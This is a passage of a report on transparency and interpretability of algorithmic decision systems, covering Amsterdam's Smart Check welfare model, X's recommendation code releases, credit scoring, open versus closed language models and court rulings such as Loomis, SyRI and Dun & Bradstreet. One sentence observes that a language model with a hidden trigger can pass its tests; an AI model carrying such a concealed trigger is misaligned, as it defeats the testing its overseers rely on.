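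Judges already have to give reasons for their sentences. *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency* (2022), a chapter in a book on AI in sentencing, argues that supporting this form of openness doesn't commit anyone to a view about algorithmic transparency. On this view, the duty to give reasons doesn't by itself require a judge who consults a risk score to explain the algorithm behind it. A judge might, for example, give full legal grounds for a sentence while relying on a psychiatrist's opinion that the judge couldn't have produced. The chapter still finds other strong reasons for algorithmic transparency. It also criticizes the field's lack of empirical research.

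*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) summarises an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that critics hold AI to a higher standard than people. People accept the decisions of judges and committees without knowing how their brains work. A hiring committee might say that a candidate's references were unconvincing, but it doesn't describe its members' brain activity. If such reasons are enough from a committee, they should be enough from an AI system.

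Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that a double standard is justified. Vaassen instead objects that the committee's reason describes what its members believed and wanted, while many philosophers deny that current AI systems have beliefs or goals. The nearest equivalent for a model would probably be a statement of which inputs changed the output. So even an equal standard seems to require some interpretability.

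### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested many of these ideas when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of cases. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted the model to flag fewer people than its caseworkers did, and a larger share of the flagged cases to contain errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

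The project was unusually open. Its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes the model's purpose, the kinds of data it used, the human checks and the impact assessments. The city also gave journalists its code, documentation and several versions of the model.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed so that people can see how it reaches its predictions. It used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and number of past addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations and flagged any applicant who scored above 0.56.

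Finally, the city defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology behind the journalists' investigation, compares this definition with three others, using the city's figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
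| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The second measure makes the model look biased against Dutch applicants, and the other three make it look biased against non-Dutch applicants. Satisfying the city's definition wouldn't have removed the conflict. The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, an innocent Dutch applicant would have had a 28% chance of being flagged (15 ÷ 53), and an innocent non-Dutch applicant about 37% (15 ÷ 40). The city had to choose which inequality to accept, and it couldn't settle that choice by reading the model.

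The city first tested the model on past applications, without affecting the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before introducing such a system, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. This supports Zerilli and colleagues' demand that people and algorithms be treated equally, since without the comparison the model's bias might have seemed a reason to prefer the caseworkers.

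To correct the model, the city changed how much each training example counted. Among past cases with real problems, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases without problems. This nearly removed the gap between the two groups, although the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

The city then piloted the corrected model on live applications in mid-2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed, and the city dropped the project.

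The model's readability seems to have helped little in finding these biases. None of the 15 factors was gender or nationality, and the bias became visible only when someone counted errors by group, much as Loi and colleagues would predict. No one has fully explained why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, because over half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real beneficiaries. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often.

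Openness contributed more, though mainly as a check on what the city had already found. European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The journalists confirmed the biases and showed how the correction had affected parents and the other measures of fairness. They still had to trust the officials' numbers, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

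The public register was less informative. Its entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and better judgement than staff among the system's advantages, and gives no results from the pilot. A citizen who relied on the entry would know what the system was for and which data it used, but not that it had failed.

Accountability was weaker still. In 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes welfare recipients. The council's objections led the city to use fewer factors and to exclude age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights, but the city went ahead. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, observe that transparency often lacks an audience able to scrutinise and challenge decisions.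 The council understood the plan well enough to object, but it had no power to stop the project. The city stopped only after the pilot missed its goals.

### Whether people use what they are given

Smart Check's auditors were specialists who had months for the work. Experiments with ordinary users give less reason to expect that people will catch a model's mistakes when they can see how it works.

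Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to predict apartment prices with the help of a model. The researchers varied whether the model used few or many factors, and whether participants could see its internal workings (a clear model) or not (a black box). Across experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people who saw a clear model with few factors were better at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. People shown a clear model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, which the researchers suspect was due to information overload.

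This is a problem for anyone who expects readability alone to work as a safeguard. Readable models may still help auditors, who can examine many cases and compare the predictions with what happened.

Other studies measure trust or perceived fairness. Aula and Erkkilä report an experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) in which explainability increased citizens' trust in algorithmic government more than accessibility did. Accessibility here means that the code is public and outside experts can analyse it. This result fits the claim that people prefer reasons to code. However, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht mention that Binns and colleagues (2018) found that the kind of explanation made no difference to how fair people judged decisions to be.

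More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. If an explanation made welfare staff more confident in Smart Check during the pilot, it could have led to more needless investigations. The city anticipated this and planned training and written instructions to discourage staff from trusting the model too much.

### Why justifications still need facts

Defenders of openness and interpretability can accept most of these criticisms and reply that nobody can justify or contest a decision without facts about it. Vaassen gives the most developed version of this reply, which is based on autonomy. People shape their lives by acting deliberately, for example by studying for a degree that a job requires. To do this, they need to know what affects the decisions that matter to them. An opaque algorithm hides that information, so it undermines their autonomy even if its decisions are accurate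 and fair.

Vaassen imagines an algorithm called GOV-1 that selects candidates for all government jobs from a questionnaire. It is more reliable than any alternative, and rejected candidates could get a second opinion from another algorithm. Still, candidates don't know what would improve their chances. They could make the same complaint about a secretive human committee, so it doesn't set a higher standard for AI. Candidates only need to know how changes in their application would change the result, so nobody has to follow every calculation.

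This is a good answer to the claim that justifications can replace knowledge of the model. Suppose the lender truthfully says that four years at an address is a short time, and that people who move often are riskier borrowers. The applicant might stay there another five years, gain 25 points, and be refused again with a score of 325 instead of 300. Clearing both missed payments would have been enough for approval. The lender's reason was legitimate, but it was bad advice because it didn't reflect how much each factor counted.

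Vaassen's argument is weaker where people can game a rule, as with Walmsley's CV filter. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a tax office, which has good reason to hide the signs of evasion it looks for. A lender has much less reason to hide that paying bills on time helps an applicant.

Contesting a decision also requires knowing what caused it. Kroll and colleagues describe an audit in which Datta and colleagues found that changing a user's gender changed which advertisements the user saw, including ones for high-paying jobs. The researchers could see only the system's inputs and outputs, so they couldn't tell what in the system caused the difference. Their result was enough to raise a complaint, but finding out what to fix would have required access to the system.

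The Participation Council objected to Smart Check because it considered screening every applicant disproportionate, not because of how the model worked. Even that objection relied on the fact that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

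## Does opening a system make it understandable?

The dispute over openness and interpretability is partly a factual one about whether people come to understand a complicated system once its owner opens it. The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a useful test because it has published parts of its recommendation system several times since 2023, leaving out different parts each time. The system fills the "For You" feed, which users see by default, with posts from accounts they follow and accounts they don't.

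### Four releases of X's code

Twitter published its first batch of code on 31 March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reviewed it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The company released code for training its ranking models but withheld the models themselves and the records of users' behaviour, which it couldn't publish without violating their privacy. Outsiders therefore couldn't run the models or see why the system had shown a particular tweet to a particular person.

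Narayanan thought the most important disclosure was the formula that combines likes, replies and other reactions into a score, which wasn't in the code. Engineers often change the formula's weights, so Twitter stores them elsewhere and had to publish them separately. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to was worth 75. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of −369 for a report to the moderators.

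On 20 January 2026, X released code for a new system built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Ten days earlier, X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised to publish all the code that recommends posts and advertisements, and to repeat this every four weeks. PPC Land (2026) found no advertising code, trained model, training data or numbers for the formula in the release. The new release was less open than the old one about these numbers, which X said it had left out "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

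The system had also become harder to read. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* describes how engineers had chosen hundreds of inputs for the 2023 version by hand. The new network receives a record of what the viewer has liked, replied to and shared, and learns what matters. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social media researcher Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier code openly showed preferences for Musk's posts. Any such preference would now be somewhere in the trained parameters. A network trained on people's reactions may also learn to promote whatever makes them angry, without X's programmers building that in.

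The main change in 2026 was to the neural network's input. Narayanan's account of the 2023 formula shows that the old system already used predictions, and X lists a neural-network ranker among that system's components. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, therefore overstated the change when he told Engadget that the old system scored posts by their actual likes and shares, while the new one uses predictions.

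The next update in the repository's notes is dated 15 May, more than four months after Musk promised monthly releases. In those notes, X (2026) describes a program that runs the whole process, from finding posts to ranking them, and a small trained two-layer network to run it on. X also added code for placing advertisements and detecting spam, but still withheld the numbers in the formula. X repeats its claim to have eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", which can be true only of the network's inputs. Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter, found a hand-tuned sum of 22 predicted actions in the scoring code, although X's notes list only 15.

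X finally published the numbers on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that this release contained the live system's settings and filters, and the code that X uses to train and run its ranking network, Phoenix. X kept some parts private. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, says these include the systems that use the language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X says spammers could learn to evade these systems if it published them. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, also lists Phoenix's trained parameters, the advertising auction and the method for compiling each user's history.

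| Release | What X added | Numbers in the formula | Trained ranking network |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code for ranking and training | Published separately | Withheld |
| January 2026 | Code for the new transformer | Withheld | Withheld |
| May 2026 | A version that runs from start to finish | Withheld | Small demonstration network only |
| August 2026 | Live settings, filters and full training code | Published | Withheld |

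### How the formula ranks two posts

For each post it might show, Phoenix estimates how likely the viewer is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. X then computes

score = Σ weight(a) × P(a)

where P(a) is the predicted probability that this viewer will take action a, and the sum runs over all the actions. X had already given this formula in January, without the weights. These weights are numbers that X's engineers set, so they are different from the "weights" of an open-weight model, which the model learns in training.

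Suppose a photo of a dog and a provocative political post compete for the top of someone's feed. The table combines five of the August weights that Antipov reports with invented probabilities. It gives points per 1,000 similar viewers to avoid long decimals.

| Action | Weight | Dog photo: chance | Dog photo: points | Political post: chance | Political post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 50.0 | 4% | 20.0 |
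| Reply | 5 | 1% | 50.0 | 4% | 200.0 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.2% | 40.0 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −43.2 | 0.3% | −129.6 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −2.3 | 0.002% | −4.7 |
| Total | | | 74.5 | | 125.7 |

The political post ranks first, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it, because the predicted replies are worth 200 points. X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. That would lower the political post's score to 94.3, and it would still rank first.

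When the August weights came out, some people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 is 468 times 0.5. X's developers added a note the next day to correct this. The formula multiplies each weight by a probability, not a count, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so reports would hardly affect the ranking without a very large weight. In the example, reports lower the dog photo's score by only 2.3 points, while likes raise it by 50. As with the lender's coefficients, the size of a weight doesn't show how much the factor affected the result.

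A score also does not measure how many people will see a post. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the audience. Doubling the dog photo's score to 149 would move it into first place, but doubling the political post's score would not change its rank, because it is already first.

Anyone can now follow this last step of the ranking, but not the steps before it. If Phoenix had put the chance of "not interested" at 0.45% instead of 0.3%, the political post would have lost another 64.8 points and dropped to 60.9, below the dog photo. Readers can use the published weights to work out that such a small difference reverses the order, but not why Phoenix arrived at 0.3%. Phoenix computed that figure from the viewer's history and the content of the post, using trained parameters that X hasn't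 released. Even if X did release them, the figure would be hard to explain, as with the output of any large neural network.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget in February that decisions were moving into networks that X's own engineers don't understand. The August release didn't reverse that shift. X's system is now in most respects more open than in 2023, but it is probably harder to interpret.

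### What outsiders learned from the code

Outsiders can now understand the parts that people wrote by hand. Antipov learned from the August code that X drops posts older than 48 hours, lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, and pushes some new posts from small accounts towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. Certain labels hide a post from strangers but not from the author's followers. This explains why users had complained for years that their regular readers still responded but new ones suddenly stopped arriving.

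X also began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where selected users can download the labels X attached to their accounts and posts in the past month. With the published rule and the downloaded label, these users can come close to explaining an individual decision, at least when it came from a hand-written rule.

The releases were much less useful for the questions researchers most wanted to answer. After the January release, users wrote popular threads advising others to post videos or stick to one topic, and Thickstun replied that nobody could draw such conclusions from the code. Mohsen Foroughifar, of Carnegie Mellon University, most wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever else its designers do. Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks to test alternative algorithms, had the code to run X's algorithm but not the model it needed.

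X can reply that the August release addresses some of this. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said in an interview quoted by Slashdot that people can now run the ranker outside the company. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X says that outside researchers independently trained and ran Phoenix before the release. This is good evidence that the code works but weak evidence about what X's own network does, because the researchers would have needed X's data to reproduce it. Narayanan pointed out in 2023 that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. A copy of Phoenix trained on artificial data could therefore rank posts quite differently from the original.

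### Whether the live system matches the code

Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk acknowledged this problem in July 2026, when he promised to invite outside reviewers to check the live system against the public code. X doesn't seem to have announced the result of any such review by early December. The researchers who trained Phoenix tested whether the code works but didn't test whether X runs it.

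A small omission can matter a lot. In late 2026, X began labelling posts that fish for replies, and according to its documentation, predicted replies to these posts don't count towards their scores. In the earlier example, the political post would lose 200 points. But Mick found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the public code leaves out the final switch for this rule. Mick reasonably guesses that X has turned it on, because the system already looks up the labels for 200 posts each time it builds a feed, but only X knows. X also didn't disclose how much influence its new models have when Musk announced in October that they would favour posts people read to the end, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

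Even accurate disclosures go out of date. By Mick's count, X changed the weight for "not interested" four times between August and early December, from −43.2 to −55.72. Mick concludes that a bored reader now hurts a post more, which is true in points. But the weight for a like rose faster, from 0.5 to 0.708, so a predicted "not interested" now cancels 79 predicted likes, down from 86. The penalty did grow relative to the weight for a new follower, which stayed at 4. Readers have to find such changes in releases as large as the latest, which changed 211 files, and Mick uses an AI model to help read them.

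### Finding out what a closed system does

Researchers have gathered some of the best evidence about X's feed without needing its code. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) reports that turning the algorithm on shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the change persisted after they went back to the chronological feed. It also reports that the algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets.

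This supports part of Wiedemann's suspicion about the feed, and reading the formula would not have shown it. The cause is still unknown. It might be X's choice of weights, the training data, or the habits of the people whose reactions the network learned to predict. An engineer who wanted to remove the effect would still have to look inside the network.

Credit scores are a more familiar case of understanding without openness. FICO, whose scores many American lenders use, keeps its formula secret but tells consumers roughly how much each type of information counts. Payment history makes up about 35% of a score, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, new credit 10%, and the mix of credit types 10%. People can act on this without seeing any code, by paying on time and keeping their debts low. In some ways they are better able to act than a user of X who knows that a copied link has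 a weight of 20 but not what makes readers copy links.

FICO warns that the percentages describe people in general and may not fit a particular person. The lender's three-factor formula shows how large the difference can be. The refused applicant's income, missed payments and short stay at the address moved the score by 20, 60 and 20 points from the average. For the second applicant, who had a low income and no missed payments, the corresponding figures were 40, 20 and 20. Averaged over the two applicants, missed payments account for 40 points out of 90, or 44%. If the lender published that share, it would be accurate for the pair but not for either applicant, whose individual shares are 60% and 25%.

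The published shares also don't show how many points a late payment will lower a score, or which facts FICO counts within a category. Outsiders can't recalculate the 35% without the formula. They can see whether their own scores fall after a late payment, which would expose a grossly false description but not a slightly flattering one. The shares are probably good enough for deciding which habit to change first, but they would be poor evidence in a dispute over whether the formula treats some group unfairly.

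Outsiders can learn more if the owner lets them test the system. Suppose the lender keeps its formula secret but has a website that returns a score for any details a visitor types in. If the visitor knows that the formula is a straight-line one with three factors, four queries are enough to recover it:

1. With zero for all three factors, the score is 300, which is the starting value.
2. With an income of 1 thousand and zeros elsewhere, it is 302, so each thousand adds 2 points.
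3. With one missed payment and zeros elsewhere, it is 260, so each missed payment takes off 40.
4. With one year at the address and zeros elsewhere, it is 305, so each year adds 5.

If the website shows only "approved" or "refused", a refused applicant can still find out what would change the result. They could keep the other details fixed and try different incomes, halving the range each time. Starting from a range of 30 to 94 thousand, six queries would locate the approval point, 55 thousand, to within a thousand. This gives the applicant useful advice, though the formula is still secret.

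These methods are reliable only as far as their assumptions hold. A visitor who wrongly assumed a straight line could be badly misled by the program with a single bend, described earlier, because small changes to the refused applicant's details would suggest that income doesn't matter.

A factor that the visitor doesn't know about is an even bigger problem. If the lender secretly added 15 points before noon, someone who ran every test in the afternoon would recover a formula that was wrong for the mornings. More queries might not help, but a list of the inputs would, because testers would then know what to vary. Even a small disclosure like this can make outside testing much more trustworthy. A language model can take any text as input, so nobody can test every possibility, and a model with a hidden trigger can therefore pass its tests.

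### When understanding requires openness

How much openness someone needs depends on what they want to find out. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for scientists who study language models. It compares open-weight models with closed ones, which turn input text into output text through a hidden process.

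A closed model is enough for two purposes: showing that some AI system can do a task, which takes only one success, and generating candidate solutions that people can check independently. For example, the validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on whether the model that produced it is open.

Michaelov and colleagues find that closed models are adequate "only in principle" for measuring how a model behaves, comparing it with others, or explaining its behaviour from its outputs. In practice, three problems hinder this work.

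The first problem, versioning, is that the model may change between tests. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to recognise prime numbers, scores differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Companies also retire old models, so nobody can now repeat the tests on those two versions of GPT-3.5. X's weights also change, but readers of its repository can at least see the published changes and date their conclusions.

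Credit assignment is the problem of telling which part of a product caused an answer. A chatbot may combine a language model with web search, a filter and hidden instructions from the company. If it does arithmetic well, the model may be good at arithmetic, or the product may be passing the sums to a calculator. Researchers who test only the finished product can't tell which is happening.

Finally, closed models restrict information. A doctor using a model for a diagnosis would want to know how confident it is, and most methods for estimating this use the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. A fully closed model returns only text. The doctor could ask it for a percentage, but that number may not match the probability the model computed.

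Companies could solve some of this without releasing any parameters. They could let researchers choose an exact version, promise to keep it available, and offer the language model separately from the rest of the product. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that gives the necessary assurances about versions. They also accept that, if one did, researchers could reliably evaluate a closed product as a whole. That is the right test for someone who wants to know how a popular chatbot answers questions about loans, but it wouldn't let researchers explain why the chatbot behaves as it does.

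A closed model isn't enough for research on internal mechanisms, such as tracing circuits. Michaelov and colleagues say open weights are only sometimes enough, because some questions also require the training data or code. For instance, a researcher who asks whether a model learned a habit from a certain kind of text needs to know what text it was trained on.

The paper makes a strong case that explaining a mechanism requires access to the system, but the system doesn't have to be published. Goodfire, for example, studies OpenAI's models from inside OpenAI, though scientists elsewhere can't repeat its work.

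X's case suggests that classifying the parts of a system is often better than classifying the whole. Its final sum is public and easy to follow, but the trained network that supplies the probabilities is neither. The table sorts examples by whether the public has the model and whether a person who had it could follow it. FICO's placement is an outside judgement, based on the traditional use of simple tables of points to produce credit scores.

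| | A person who had it could follow it | Nobody can yet follow it in full |
|---|---|---|
| **The public has it** | Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrests; X's final sum, with the August weights | Olmo, including its data, code and parameters |
| **The public doesn't have it** | FICO's credit scores, probably; COMPAS, if Rudin is right that it is only secret | X's trained Phoenix network; the models behind ChatGPT and Claude |

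## What courts and laws require of each

If Rudin is right that only secrecy keeps people from understanding COMPAS, publishing how it weighs its factors would make it understandable. A Wisconsin defendant argued in court that this secrecy violated his rights, and lost. Courts in The Hague and Luxembourg have since required more transparency, and legislators have written openness and interpretability into law. Some of these legal duties concern only openness, but the ones most useful to a refused applicant usually require some interpretability as well.

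### Loomis and the secret weighting

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included three COMPAS risk scores, all high. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, ruling out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores.

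Loomis knew that the judge had used COMPAS, which company made it, what facts about him went in and what scores came out. He didn't know how the program weighed those facts, which its developer, Northpointe, treats as a trade secret. He argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the information used to sentence him was accurate. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took gender into account. His expert witness testified that the judge didn't know whether the program was comparing Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

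The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Loomis. *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016) held that judges may consider a COMPAS score if they observe certain limits. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind his score, even if he couldn't check the calculation. It considered the sentence individual enough because other factors supported it, and the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The court also found that Loomis hadn't proved that the judge relied on gender.

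The argument about checking the inputs is weak. An applicant who confirms that the lender correctly recorded two missed payments still doesn't know whether each one lowers the score by 40 points or 4. The court partly acknowledged the problem by requiring written warnings with every score. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, from Today's General Counsel, the warnings cover the secret method, the lack of testing in Wisconsin, and studies questioning whether COMPAS disproportionately rates Black offenders as high risk. The court also barred judges from using the score to decide how long a sentence should be, but they may still take it into account without knowing how the inputs are weighted.

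In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result in a separate opinion but wrote that a judge who considers a tool like COMPAS must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. She also complained that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. Requiring judges to give reasons is a sensible safeguard, but it is hard to reason carefully about a score without knowing what produced it.

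### SyRI and a model the court could not examine

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records from different public bodies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups sued the state. They wanted to know which data and risk indicators SyRI used, but the state refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The legislation didn't require the government to tell people individually that SyRI had processed their data or flagged them, so many people lacked notice, which is the first step of openness.

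In February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that detecting fraud is a legitimate aim, but held that the law didn't balance this aim fairly against people's privacy. It called the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (translation by Bouter, 2020). It was also concerned that SyRI might link people to fraud because of their low income or migrant background, and that nobody outside the government could check for this. Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, reports that the government didn't appeal, so the judgment is final.

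The two sides also disagreed about what kind of model SyRI was. The claimants suspected self-learning software, while the state described a simple comparison of records. The state hadn't disclosed the model, so the court couldn't determine who was right or whether SyRI was inscrutable as well as secret.

Loomis and SyRI both involved a government that relied on a secret risk model, but the secrecy hurt different sides. Loomis had to prove that the judge had relied on an improper factor, and he couldn't get the evidence. In SyRI, the Dutch state had to justify interfering with people's privacy, so withholding the model weakened its case. Loomis also challenged only his own sentence, which had other grounds, whereas the Dutch claimants challenged the legislation behind the whole system. The rulings are therefore less contradictory than they look, and neither gave the challengers the model.

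### Why a formula is not an explanation

The most detailed ruling came from a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An operator refused the contract to an Austrian woman, whom the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes certain automated decisions about them.

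The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, although the operator had refused her for having bad credit. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law. The agency still gave her no more information, so CK asked another court to enforce the ruling.

That court asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert listed CK's own data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The Austrian court then asked the EU's highest court how much of this the GDPR requires.

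In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to someone's data to reach a particular result. The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, and the court reasoned that they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for them. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough on its own. The company must provide this explanation even if the calculation is complex.

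If the lender sent the refused applicant every parameter of its neural network, it would be completely open about the model but would still break the law. The three-factor formula might well be enough if it had plain labels and the applicant's own figures filled in, because it is short and the ruling is about complex formulas.

The Court suggested that a company might comply by telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that a record with no missed payments would have been enough for the loan. If the lender used a neural network, it could work this out by rerunning the network with different inputs. The lender could therefore meet a legal duty to explain its decision without anyone understanding how the network works inside.

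Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case, SCHUFA (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The ruling addresses an argument that agencies like Dun & Bradstreet might make, that they only supply scores and leave the decisions to their customers.

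Austrian law generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a country can't decide every case in advance like this. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This is graded access, like the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI have with outside assessors, except that here a public authority decides what to pass on.

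### Whether the GDPR grants a right to explanation

Scholars had argued about this since before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed, and that the law gave people only a more limited right to be informed about how a system works in general. They made three main arguments:

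1. The GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71. Recitals are introductory passages that help to interpret a law but aren't binding themselves.
2. Article 22(3), which is binding, lists the safeguards for automated decisions. It includes human intervention and the right to contest the decision, but not an explanation.
3. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to give information about the logic when they collect the data or soon afterwards, usually before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so it probably means the same kind of general information.

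Selbst and Powles replied later in 2017 that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that general information could be separated from an explanation of one decision. For example, if applicants know the lender's formula and their own data, they can work out their scores.

The 2025 ruling largely supports Selbst and Powles. The Court found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15 and used recital 71 only to interpret it, which avoids the first argument. It answered the second by reasoning that people can't make proper use of the safeguards in Article 22(3) without understanding the decision. On the third, it held that the explanation covers both the mechanism and the result for the person concerned.

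The scholars who denied that the right existed were more successful on what an explanation should contain. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, later recommended telling people what would have changed the decision, partly because companies could do this without explaining how their systems work internally. The Court accepted that this kind of explanation could be enough. So the right exists, but it requires much less than some early supporters hoped and some companies feared.

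### Duties to disclose

The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties that apply whether or not a system processes personal data. Article 50 is mainly about notice. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Organisations that use AI to produce deepfakes or recognise emotions must also disclose this. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that these duties apply whatever the system's level of risk. Under Article 50, customers would have to be told that a chatbot like the one Aer Lingus used is a machine, even if they didn't ask. But loan applicants don't interact with a system that calculates their credit score in the background, so they have to rely on the GDPR instead, which requires companies to disclose such automated decisions.

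Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The main duties, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), are to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Only the summary has to be public. Regulators can request the documentation, and companies that build on the model receive a version of it. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence and publish its parameters and architecture are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risks. They must still publish the summary, so they can't offer the download as a substitute for all information about the training data.

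California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in September 2025, is even more clearly a disclosure law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses, its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

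A developer can do all this without knowing why its model gives any particular answer. The law also lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, though they must describe and justify what they left out as far as their reasons for secrecy permit. The developer therefore first decides what to remove, whereas the Court of Justice gave that decision to a regulator or court.

### Duties to explain

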